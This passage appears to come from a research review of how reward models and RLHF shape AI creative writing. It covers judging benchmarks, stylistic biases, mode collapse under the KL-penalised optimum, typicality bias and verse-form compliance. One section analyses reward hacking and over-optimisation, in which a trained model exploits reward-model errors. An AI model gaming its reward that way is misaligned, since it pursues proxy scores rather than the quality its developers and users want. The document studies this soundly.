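StoryReward did better on these items, but it may have learned its own shortcut by recognising signs of human authorship as well as good storytelling. In many of its training pairs, the preferred text was a human story or an AI story written with a human one as a guide. The team had seen this risk in early trials, when they paired human stories directly with AI ones. The reward model quickly learned to tell them apart but performed poorly, which the team attributed to the large gap in quality and to surface differences. They switched to subtler contrasts, such as a human story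 against an AI rewrite that changed only the ending.

### Why the results differ so much

| Test | Texts | Source of the preference | Chance | Best zero-shot judge | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench | AI texts, screened for errors | Trained annotators, who rewarded originality | 50% | 68.7% (English) | Score-only average 52.7%; best reasoning model 81.8% (English) |
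| LitBench | Human stories | Reddit votes | 50% | 73% | 78% after training on the same forum |
| StoryRMB | Mostly AI stories | Votes by language models, checked by people | 25% | 66.3% | Existing 14.9–49.7%; trained for stories 75.0% |

The tests differ first in what they control for. WritingPreferenceBench screens out the errors that reward models are best at finding, while LitBench balances length across the whole dataset but does not control for differences in skill. WritingPreferenceBench also matches texts by length, but the matching must be loose, because in English the lengths of the preferred texts vary about three times as much as those of the rejected texts. If the two texts in every pair were nearly equal in length, the variation would be similar.

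The tests also base their correct answers on different people's preferences. An annotator whose rubric ranks originality above competence may reject a neat story that a Reddit reader would upvote. A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on another without being inconsistent.

Training on data from the same source as the benchmark probably matters most for LitBench, where it raised the score from 58% to 78% at one model size. The score-only models in WritingPreferenceBench were not trained on its annotators' choices.

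These differences all occur together, so comparing the headline figures cannot show how much each one contributes. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps by testing the same reward models on several benchmarks. RM-R1-14B, a larger relative of the model that scored 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench, scored 65.1% on LitBench and 58.9% on another set of writing comparisons. UltraRM-13B scored far lower than RM-R1-14B on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models (57.2% against 81.1%), but higher on LitBench (69.8% against 65.1%). A model's skill at judging answers in general is therefore a poor guide to its skill at judging stories.

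It is also unclear whether reward models judge better when they reason before choosing. On LitBench, reasoning first lowered the accuracy of trained reward models from 78% to 72%. Fein and colleagues trained the reasoning models to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which scores 70% on LitBench, so the models may also have learned its preferences. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a reward model that writes a critique before choosing. Its comparison figures, 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for trained score-only models, match those for LitBench.

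Li and colleagues point out that a reward model can reach the correct verdict for bad reasons, since there are only two possible answers. Training then reinforces those reasons. They checked this on general requests with human critiques, using GPT-5.5 to compare the model's arguments with the human critic's. When they gave a reward model no credit for the quality of its critiques, 25.8% of its correct verdicts rested on arguments that largely failed to match the human critic's. Adding that credit reduced the share to 17.1%.

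### Length, lists and empty wording

A reward model that cannot recognise originality still has to score every text, and it may rely on features that are easier to detect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by having a language model rewrite answers to general questions, changing one feature at a time. The rewrites added length without substance, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery of the user. In the jargon version, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

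Rewriting can also change other things, such as the smoothness of the prose. So the team had the model rewrite each altered answer a second time to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites, since side effects of rewriting should appear in both. They tested four reward models and three zero-shot judges. For each feature, they also asked three people to choose between the answers in each of 100 pairs.

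The reward models and judges disagreed with the majority of human readers on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they contradicted people more than half the time. They agreed with people fairly well on lists, which both tended to favour. Overall, people mildly disliked the five features (average correlation with their choices of −0.12), while a reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36).

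Some of this bias may come from the training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs that the four reward models had learned from. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 54.4% corresponds to a gap of less than 0.2 points, but the reward models favored jargon by much more. They probably learned to reward jargon because it often appeared in answers that raters liked for other reasons, and it is easier to detect than those reasons.

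The team then tried to correct the bias with extra training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far.

These experiments used informational questions, and creative writing may call for different qualities. A poem, for example, may be vague on purpose. Still, tests on stories show some of the same problems. LitBench's reward model favoured longer stories until the team balanced the training pairs. On StoryRMB, GPT-4o picked the preferred story 73.3% of the time when the stories differed most in fluency, but only 63.7% when they differed most in creativity. Most existing reward models that beat chance also did best on fluency or relevance to the premise,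 and usually did worst on characterisation. A fluent story with flat characters may therefore score too high.

### Language models as judges

Zero-shot judges share several of these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness, and these results come close to showing that judges overrate elaborate but empty prose. However, the padded answers were explanations, and a judge might treat an overwritten description in a story differently.

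A judge of poetry also has to notice whether a poem follows its form. Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, tested this on imitations of Tang poetry, a classical Chinese tradition with strict rules for tone and rhyme. Six small open models wrote about 15,000 poems. Each model then rated all the poems, including its own, from 1 to 5 on prosody (how well the poem followed the rules of sound), theme, emotion, imagery and language.

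Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek received the highest ratings from the other models, with about equal scores. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry then rated 50 poems by each, without knowing which model had written them. They gave Qwen an average of 4.53, compared with 3.76 for Gemma and 3.72 for DeepSeek. Gemma's poems scored 4.56 for staying on theme but only 1.72 for prosody. They often broke the rules, and English words sometimes appeared in the Chinese lines. The model judges did not mark Gemma down for this.

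Across the 150 poems, the judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the scholars'. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.31 for theme, 0.20 for prosody and 0.10 for imagery. Only one scholar rated each poem, so that scholar's taste may account for some of the mismatch. Taste doesn't easily explain Gemma's prosody score, because whether a poem follows tone patterns or contains stray English words is largely a matter of fact.

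Ma and colleagues call this an echo chamber, in which models with similar training data share wrong standards. Their data fit that explanation, but the judges may have been unable to check tone patterns. The judges were also small models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might notice more. Three judges rated their own poems higher than the other judges did and three rated theirs lower, so they did not consistently favour their own work.

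The judges agreed with one another more on prosody than on any other quality. A developer without expert readers might have taken this as evidence that the prosody ratings were reliable. StoryRMB relies on a similar inference when it accepts a ranking because four models agree, although a person also checks the result.

### How a weak reward model steers training

A reward model with near 50% accuracy on matched pairs can still influence training strongly, because its scores may consistently follow something other than quality. Suppose a model writes eight limericks about a baker, four of them in ornate wording. The reward model's scores don't separate good jokes from bad ones, but they average 0.2 points higher for the ornate limericks. Under the group comparison that Olmo 3 used, ornate limericks then receive an average training signal of +0.1 and plain ones −0.1.

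The same pattern repeats on later prompts. A limerick with a good joke scores above the group's average about as often as below it, so over thousands of prompts the effects on joke quality roughly cancel out. The model's wording becomes more ornate, but its jokes don't improve. The pressure towards ornate wording eases only when all eight limericks are equally ornate, or when a KL penalty outweighs the reward for further change. If the reward model can faintly detect quality, training also favours better jokes slightly, but the wording still changes faster if the reward model detects ornateness more reliably.

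Ying and colleagues warn that training on such unstable preferences could reward imitation of a style over quality, but they did not train a model to test this. Similarly, if a reward model overlooked violations of the tone rules, as the Tang poetry judges did, it would score a poem that broke the rules as highly as one that kept them, and training would not reward the language model for learning them.

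## Why maximising approval narrows what a model writes

A flawed reward model can make a language model's wording more ornate without improving its jokes. But RLHF can narrow a model's writing even when the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly, because a small difference in approval between two poems can become a large difference in how often the model writes them.

The argument that maximising approval narrows what a model writes is mostly mathematical. It starts from the model that would exactly maximise the RLHF objective, then adds assumptions about what raters like.

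### Reward without a penalty

Suppose 51% of raters prefer limerick A and 49% prefer limerick B. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to show what happens when training maximises reward alone. An accurate reward model gives A a slightly higher score, so the average score is highest when the model writes A every time, although almost half of the raters preferred B.

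In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) call this distribution collapse and regard it as unavoidable when reward is the only goal. The KL penalty counteracts the collapse, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the rest of the objective keeps pushing the model toward it, so developers have to tune the penalty's strength carefully.

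### The optimum with the KL penalty

Written out as sums for a single prompt, the penalised objective is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where both sums run over every possible answer y. Taking −β outside gives a single sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Let Z be their total. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

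π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z. The last term is the same whatever the model does. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, build their method on this formula, so the same optimum applies to DPO.

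In the formula, π*(y) is the probability that the ideally trained model writes answer y. As before, π_ref is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it drops out of any comparison between two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β).

Training exaggerates raters' preferences when β is below 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer, so the exponential in this ratio equals those odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either limerick and 57% of raters prefer A. With β at 1, the trained model writes A 57% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes A 94% of the time, and with β at 0.05, 99.6%.

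A wider reward gap has the same effect as a smaller β, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the reward gap is one point, and a model trained with β at 0.1 writes B about once in 22,000 attempts. The value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The starting model is the initial belief about which poem to write, and the reward is the evidence. When β is 0.1, one 57–43 split counts as ten independent pieces of evidence that all favour the same poem.

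### What the starting model contributes

If two poems have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the starting model. This limits the argument so far, because if raters like three poems equally and the reward model reflects that, optimal training doesn't change the poems' relative probabilities.

Keeping the starting model's ratios does not guarantee variety, though, because those ratios may be very uneven. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, before preference training. The models often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Differences in length may explain part of this imbalance, since every extra token makes an exact text less probable.

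Suppose the starting model favours poem A over poem B by 99 to 1, but 70% of raters prefer B. If β, which sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 1, the trained model still writes B only 2.3% of the time. If β is 0.1, it writes B 98% of the time. Neither setting matches the raters' 70–30 split. Xiao and colleagues show that matching it requires a β of 1 and a starting model that favours neither poem.

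Researchers disagree about whether to call this mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model could write, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the optimum of the same kind of objective is often highly concentrated, so a model loses variety when training succeeds. It mentions a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers as common causes.

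Both claims are correct under their own definitions. An answer with a probability of one in 22,000 is still possible, but a user who asks for ten limericks will almost certainly not see it. For someone reading the model's poems, how concentrated the probabilities are matters more than whether any of them is exactly zero.

### Adding typicality bias

The argument so far assumes nothing about the raters' taste. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) add the assumption that raters tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They draw on psychology research finding that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text that is easy to process seems truer and better written.

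They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to a text, which is higher for conventional phrasing than for unusual phrasing. For a given prompt, the learned reward is then:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + ε.

Here r_true(y) is the text's real quality, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Because ε is the same for all answers to a prompt, it cancels out. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum turns exp(α · log π_ref(y) / β) into π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The starting model's own probability is already in the formula, so the two combine:

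π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". When α is zero, the exponent is 1 and the starting ratios survive. When α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and training makes likely texts even more likely at the expense of the rest.

Suppose the starting model gives three equally good poems probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives the new probabilities. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5.

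| | Poem 1 | Poem 2 | Poem 3 | Chance that two requests return the same poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Exponent 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Exponent 5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The last column is the collision probability, a measure of variety that Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) use in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Its inverse is the number of equally likely poems that would produce the same amount of repetition. That number is 2.6 for the starting model, 2.0 for the model with exponent 2, and 1.2 for the model with exponent 5.

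No rater in this example thinks the first poem is better written, so typicality decides which poem they prefer. Zhang and colleagues argue that such ties are common in creative writing, where many answers to a prompt may be equally good. The bias can also outweigh a real difference in quality. With exponent 5 and β at 0.1, the third poem would be as frequent as the first only if unbiased raters preferred it 61% of the time. Without typicality bias, 52% would be enough.

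### How Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that human raters scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as true quality and helpfulness as the approval that training would reward. This gave them 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness score.

They then computed each answer's average log probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with the Llama model and 0.65 with the GLM model, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other won about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically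 for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a simpler check on four preference datasets, labelled by people, GPT-4 or a mixture of sources. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, across models and datasets. With 2,500 pairs in each sample, the lowest figure could be chance, but most are too high for that. The check doesn't hold quality constant, though, and good answers may be both more probable and more popular.

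### Familiarity or clarity?

The HelpSteer estimate controls for correctness but not for clarity. Two answers can be equally correct while one is well organised and the other rambles, and a base model will often assign the clear one a higher probability. A rater who calls the clear answer more helpful is judging it properly, so clarity belongs in r_true, and leaving it out will make the estimate of α too large.

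Porter and Machery's participants probably preferred the AI poems partly because they found them easier to follow. Training on their choices would favour predictable poems and so narrow the model's output, whether participants were biased towards the familiar or reasonably wanted to know what a poem meant. But if they wanted clarity, removing the preference would also remove something readers want.

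*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier research showing that generated text gets worse at both ends of the probability range. Very improbable text is often incoherent, and human writing is not at the most probable end. A single positive α therefore can't describe readers' preferences across the whole range. Raters might strongly prefer a coherent answer to a garbled one but have no preference between a good conventional poem and a good unusual one, and a straight line fitted to all their choices would still slope upwards.

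HelpSteer does not show which of these holds for poems, because its ratings measure helpfulness, not literary merit. The bias α may also vary with the instructions that raters receive. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench gave their top score to original writing, so α could be small or even negative for their choices.

### The size of the effect

Even if α measures only a bias, its published value of 0.57 doesn't convert directly into an exponent. The derivation uses the log probability of the whole text, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token. Using 0.57 anyway, with β at 0.1, would give an exponent of 6.7 and put 97% of the probability on the first of the three poems.

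For poems of equal length, the estimate can be converted by dividing it by the number of tokens. If each poem has 50 tokens, α becomes 0.0114 and the exponent falls to about 1.11. The three poems then have probabilities of 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, close to where they began. A smaller β would strengthen the effect, and at β = 0.01 the exponent would be about 2.1. The HelpSteer result is therefore better evidence that a bias towards typical text exists than that the bias is strong enough to cause severe collapse.

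The three-poem example is also a simplification, because a real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts, many of which differ by only a few words. Training might reduce the number of distinct texts without much changing the range of subjects or forms, or it might narrow that range while leaving nearly as many distinct texts. The formula alone cannot show which kind of variety is lost.

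Some evidence suggests that models strongly favour one answer even when no answer is better than another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice among options, models returned the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the most probable option was over a million times as likely as an alternative. This fits the idea that typicality bias breaks ties in favour of the answer to which the base model already gave the highest probability. However, the study attributes the failure to instruction tuning, which can include imitation as well as preference training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of typicality bias.

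Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether trained models prefer predictable writing. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at several stages of training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The fine-tuned versions wrote more predictable stories than the base models, though by one measure almost all of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

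The trained versions barely changed as judges. When they were asked which of two stories was better, no version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, on the researchers' best estimates. The experiment used only ten prompts, so a shift of about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Raters could also still have had a typicality bias, because a model's judgment of two stories is different from the reward used to train it. But the result shows that a model can write more predictably without coming to prefer predictable writing as a judge.

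### Pooling different tastes

Training can narrow a model's output even if no rater prefers familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that combining the preferences of raters with different tastes into one score amounts to a Borda count. This voting method ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. An option that everyone finds acceptable can win such a vote without being anyone's favourite.

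Suppose a model is equally likely at the start to write any of four limericks about the baker. One is a neat joke, one is strange, one is pleasant but forgettable, and one is clumsy. Half the raters rank them in the order neat, pleasant, clumsy, strange. The other half rank them strange, pleasant, clumsy, neat. Everyone prefers the pleasant limerick to the clumsy one, and every other pairing splits the raters evenly.

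If the developers collect equally many labels for each pairing, the pleasant limerick wins two-thirds of its comparisons, while the neat joke and the strange limerick each win half. The Bradley–Terry model scores the pleasant limerick about 0.53 points above those two. With β at 0.1, the optimally trained model writes the pleasant limerick 99% of the time, even though every rater would have preferred something else and the reward model summarised their votes accurately.

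The style a model learns also depends on who rates its writing. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when annotators agree little more than chance would predict, the majority vote is not a stable consensus and may change with the sample of annotators. Lay readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed on writing quality at close to chance level, so the same may be true of ordinary readers' judgements of fiction. A developer who recruited different raters could get a model with a different but still narrow default style.

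### Over-optimisation

Training can also narrow a model's output through reward hacking, in which the model exploits the reward model's errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a stage of training when raising the learned reward, a proxy for what raters want, lowers the true reward.

Measuring this with people would require new ratings throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoided that expense by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold-standard model. As training moved a language model away from its starting point, its gold-standard score rose and then fell, while the proxy score came to overestimate it.

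DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true approval. A formula from the earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks when log d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for instance, it peaks when d is about 2.7, and by the time d reaches 7.4 the entire gain has gone. Correcting for answer length did not cure the problem and may have made it worse.

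The reward model errors that lower quality in over-optimisation can also reduce variety. In the three-poem example, suppose the poems are equally good but the reward model scores the first 0.2 points too low and the third 0.2 points too high. With β at 0.1, the probabilities change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, so the model now mostly writes the poem it was originally least likely to write.

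### How to tell the causes apart

If typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text, caused the narrowing, then among equally good poems, preference training would make those the starting model was already most likely to write even more common. This could happen even with a single rater and a reward model that predicted that rater's preferences perfectly. It would stop if researchers removed the preference for familiar text from the labels but kept the judgements of quality.

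If pooling raters' preferences causes the narrowing, the narrowing should depend on the mix of raters. Separate reward models for readers who like neat jokes and readers who like strangeness should produce two writing models with different styles, and each group should prefer its own model to the pooled one. The poem that scores highest with the pooled raters could also be one that the starting model rarely wrote. Pooling could not cause narrowing if there were only one rater or if all the raters had the same taste.

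When a model is over-optimised, the reward model's score keeps rising while fresh human ratings rise and then fall. Typicality bias and pooling can narrow a model without that fall, because raters may still approve of each poem as the poems become more alike. More labels should help with over-optimisation by making the reward model more accurate, but Skobelev and colleagues note that mechanisms built into the preferences and the objective persist however much preference data developers collect.

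These causes can act together. If raters slightly prefer polished phrasing, the reward model may exaggerate that preference, and a small β will amplify it further. The experiments on HelpSteer and on gold-standard reward models each examined one part of this process, and neither involved training a model to write poems while varying each cause separately.

### Does training reach the optimum?

These calculations describe a model that maximises the objective exactly, but real training stops earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian interpretation holds only as training converges. It adds that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a chosen distance from its starting point. The 2022 study of over-optimisation similarly found that a penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but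 did not measurably improve the gold-standard score.

A model may keep more variety than the formula predicts if its training stops early. Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias they describe, but argue that it cannot remove the bias, because each training step still moves the model towards a biased target.

Training might also narrow a model more than its objective requires. The essay *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes some of the narrowing to the rule that adjusts the model after each reward, and proposes an alternative under which an action can receive only a finite amount of reinforcement. If this is right, a better choice of β would not fully solve the problem.

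Some developers leave out the penalty, as the Olmo 3 team did in its final stage of training. An optimal model would then give only the top-scoring answer to each prompt, unless several answers tied, so how much variety survives depends on how far the developers take the training.

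## Whether models keep to a requested verse form

Checking a poem against each rule of its form separately is a more reliable test of what trained models do than rating the poem's quality, because readers who disagree about whether a sonnet is beautiful can still agree on how many lines it has.

### One form, several checks

A villanelle has rules for its length, stanzas, rhymes, refrains and, often, metre. A poem can follow some of these rules and break others, so whether a model can write a villanelle rarely has a yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to check each rule separately. A program can easily count lines and find repeated ones. To check rhymes and syllables, it needs a pronouncing dictionary, which leaves out rare words and misses most near-rhymes.

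Even a single check can be strict or lenient. *Shaer* (2026), which presents a model for writing Arabic poetry, scores metre separately from length and measures length in two ways. The exact score counts only poems with the requested number of half-lines. The softer score gives partial credit, which shrinks as the error grows and reaches zero when the error is as large as the number requested. If the credit shrinks in proportion, a fifteen-line sonnet would score 0.93 and a 25-line limerick would score zero, though both fail the exact check. For metre, a program classifies each verse, and a poem passes if the majority are in the right metre, so three verses out of five would be enough.

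### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote

For English forms, the most detailed counts come from older models. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in 24 forms and styles, on about 40 subjects. They worded each request in three ways. One named only the subject and form, another also told the model not to use those words in the poem, and the third asked for a poem about something specific. This produced 120 poems per form from each model, or 5,760 in all. For comparison, they collected 3,692 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets, which label many poems by form.

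GPT-4 kept very well to the length each form requires. Its median sonnet had 14 lines, its median villanelle 19 and its median sestina (six stanzas of six lines, then one of three) 39. Apart from outliers, all its sonnets had exactly 14 lines. GPT-3.5 had the same medians but was much less consistent. A quarter of its responses to sonnet requests had 32 lines or more, usually because it had written several sonnets in a row.

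GPT-4 kept closer to the standard lengths of verse forms than the human poets did, partly because some poets broke the rules on purpose. Bino A. Realuyo ends his poem "Euler's Equation" by calling its last line "the fifteenth line of a sonnet", and Swinburne wrote a double sestina with twelve-line stanzas.

Length is the easiest rule to follow, though, and the study's evidence on rhyme and metre is less complete. Walsh and colleagues used the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a list of American pronunciations, to find rhymes. On average, 65.2% of the lines in a GPT-4 poem rhymed, compared with 29.5% in a human poem. Every sonnet by either model contained at least one rhyme, but this doesn't show that the rhymes followed a sonnet's scheme.

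Walsh and colleagues judged metre by hand because a word's stress can depend on its place in the line. In Tennyson's "I cannot rest from travel: I will drink", the first "I" is unstressed and the second is stressed. They read six poems per form from each source, 426 in total. The metre was mainly iambic in almost 74% of the GPT-3.5 poems, about 53% of the GPT-4 poems and just under 40% of the human ones. They suspect that GPT-4's figure is lower than GPT-3.5's because GPT-4 was better at avoiding iambic metre in forms that don't call for it, such as haiku. Six poems per form are too few to estimate how often either model got the metre of a particular form right.

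Quatrains, or four-line stanzas, made up 66.8% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 59.6% of GPT-4's, against 16.7% in the human poems. The requests account for part of this gap. Five of the 24 requested forms normally include quatrains: the ballad, the pantoum, common measure, the villanelle and the quatrain itself. These forms made up 21% of the requests but only 10% of the human sample. But 63.3% of GPT-4's poems contained at least one quatrain, so quatrains must also have appeared in many poems for which another form was requested.

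### A limerick in twenty lines

GPT-4's good record on length did not extend to limericks. The median limerick from both models had 25 lines, five times the usual number. (The human sample had only seven limericks, so the comparison here is with the rule.)

When Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a limerick about social commentaries, it wrote five quatrains about smartphones and online opinion. They use this poem to illustrate what they call the model's default mode, rhymed quatrains in iambic metre. Another request, for a limerick about Memorial Day, the American holiday for the war dead, produced a stanza with the short middle lines "We honor the brave, / Who life for us gave", followed by 20 more lines in the same form. The two poems do very differently on the checks:

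| Check | Rule | Social commentaries | Memorial Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 5 | Fails: 20 | Fails: 25 |
| Stanza | One of five lines | Fails: five quatrains | Five stanzas of the right size |
| Rhyme scheme | AABBA | Fails: AABB | Passes |
| Line length | Lines 3 and 4 shorter | Fails: lines roughly equal | Passes in the first stanza |
| Metre | Mostly anapaestic | Fails: mostly iambic | Passes in the first stanza |
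| Subject | As requested | Passes | Passes |
| Comic tone | Customary | Passes | Fails: solemn |

The poem about social commentaries fails every formal check, but a rater could easily like it. It stays on its subject and has a good joke in the line "Russian bots to kitty memes". Its ten couplets all rhyme, though two are only near-rhymes ("lens" with "begins" and "chime" with "online"). A rater who remembers only that limericks are funny and rhyme might approve it.

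The Memorial Day poem is closer to five limericks than to one failed limerick. Walsh and colleagues found that both models often strung together several limericks of the proper length, so the 25-line median mostly reflects how many limericks the models wrote. They comment that the models can write a limerick but "don't know *when* to stop". A program that required five lines would reject both poems without distinguishing between them.

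### Tokens and sound

A language model receives text as tokens, each represented by a number from a fixed list, rather than as letters or sounds. The numbers for "woes" and "blows" do not show that the words rhyme. Tokens don't match syllables either, since a two-syllable word may be a single token. Even spelling would be an unreliable guide to rhyme, because "love" and "move" share an ending but don't rhyme.

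A model can still learn about sound from text, because neighbouring lines of verse often end in rhyming words, and dictionaries and language lessons spell out pronunciations. But a model that has learned how words sound may not be able to use this when composing a line.

*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested whether models that can give the pronunciation of Chinese text can also use it. Chinese characters give less help with pronunciation than English spelling does, but models were generally better than people at writing a character's pronunciation in pinyin, the official system for spelling Chinese sounds in Roman letters. People and models also had to identify common four-character idioms from nonsense strings that sounded exactly like them. People got almost all of these right, while GPT-4o got 61.8%. GPT-4o could do each step separately but often failed to combine them. It converted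 the strings to pinyin correctly 99.6% of the time and recovered the idiom from the pinyin 94.6% of the time.

In another test, models had to write a sentence that rhymed with a line from a song. The easier version required a rhyme on the last syllable and the harder one on the last two.

| Model | One-syllable rhyme | Two-syllable rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 8.3% |
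| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 83.0% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 97.0% | 84.8% |

Models that reason at length before answering can spell out the sounds and compare them, which probably explains most of their advantage. Their mistakes fit this account. They sometimes misidentified the last or next-to-last character, and DeepSeek-R1 rhymed *qù* with *gǔ*, whose vowels sound different but are written with the same letter in pinyin. But reasoning lowered the small model Qwen3-8B's score on the easier version from 39.9% to 12.6%, because the model tended to get stuck repeating itself.

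Yue and colleagues note that in languages such as English and Greek, alphabetic spelling, and therefore the tokens, can give clues to sound. These clues are evidently not enough for models to rhyme reliably. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of the poems that models wrote in Modern Greek met its rules for rhyme, until the researchers added a program that analysed the sounds. The study suggests that the problem is worse in languages with less training text.

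### "Cannot" and "does not"

A model may break a verse form's rules because it can't follow them, or because it can but usually writes something else. The distinction affects what preference training could achieve. Ideally, training scales the starting model's probability of writing each poem according to the poem's reward. Even a modest reward could therefore make correct limericks common if the starting model wrote them one time in ten, but if it almost never wrote one, raters would hardly ever see one to reward.

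GPT-4 wrote quatrains about smartphones although it could write limericks, as its proper limerick stanzas for Memorial Day show. Much the same is true of rhyme in English, which models can produce even when they don't. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had sixteen open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, write about 1.1 million poems. They had first doubted that models could rhyme at all, but found that each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. Some of these rhymes must be accidental, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems and not all of them were meant to rhyme, but a few memorised pairs would supply far fewer words.

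The models used some rhymes much more than others. The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for between 30.7% and 49.8% of the rhymes in each model's poems. Larger models rhymed more words, but rhyming words did not make up a significantly larger share of their vocabulary. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that repetitive rhyming is a separate problem from being unable to rhyme.

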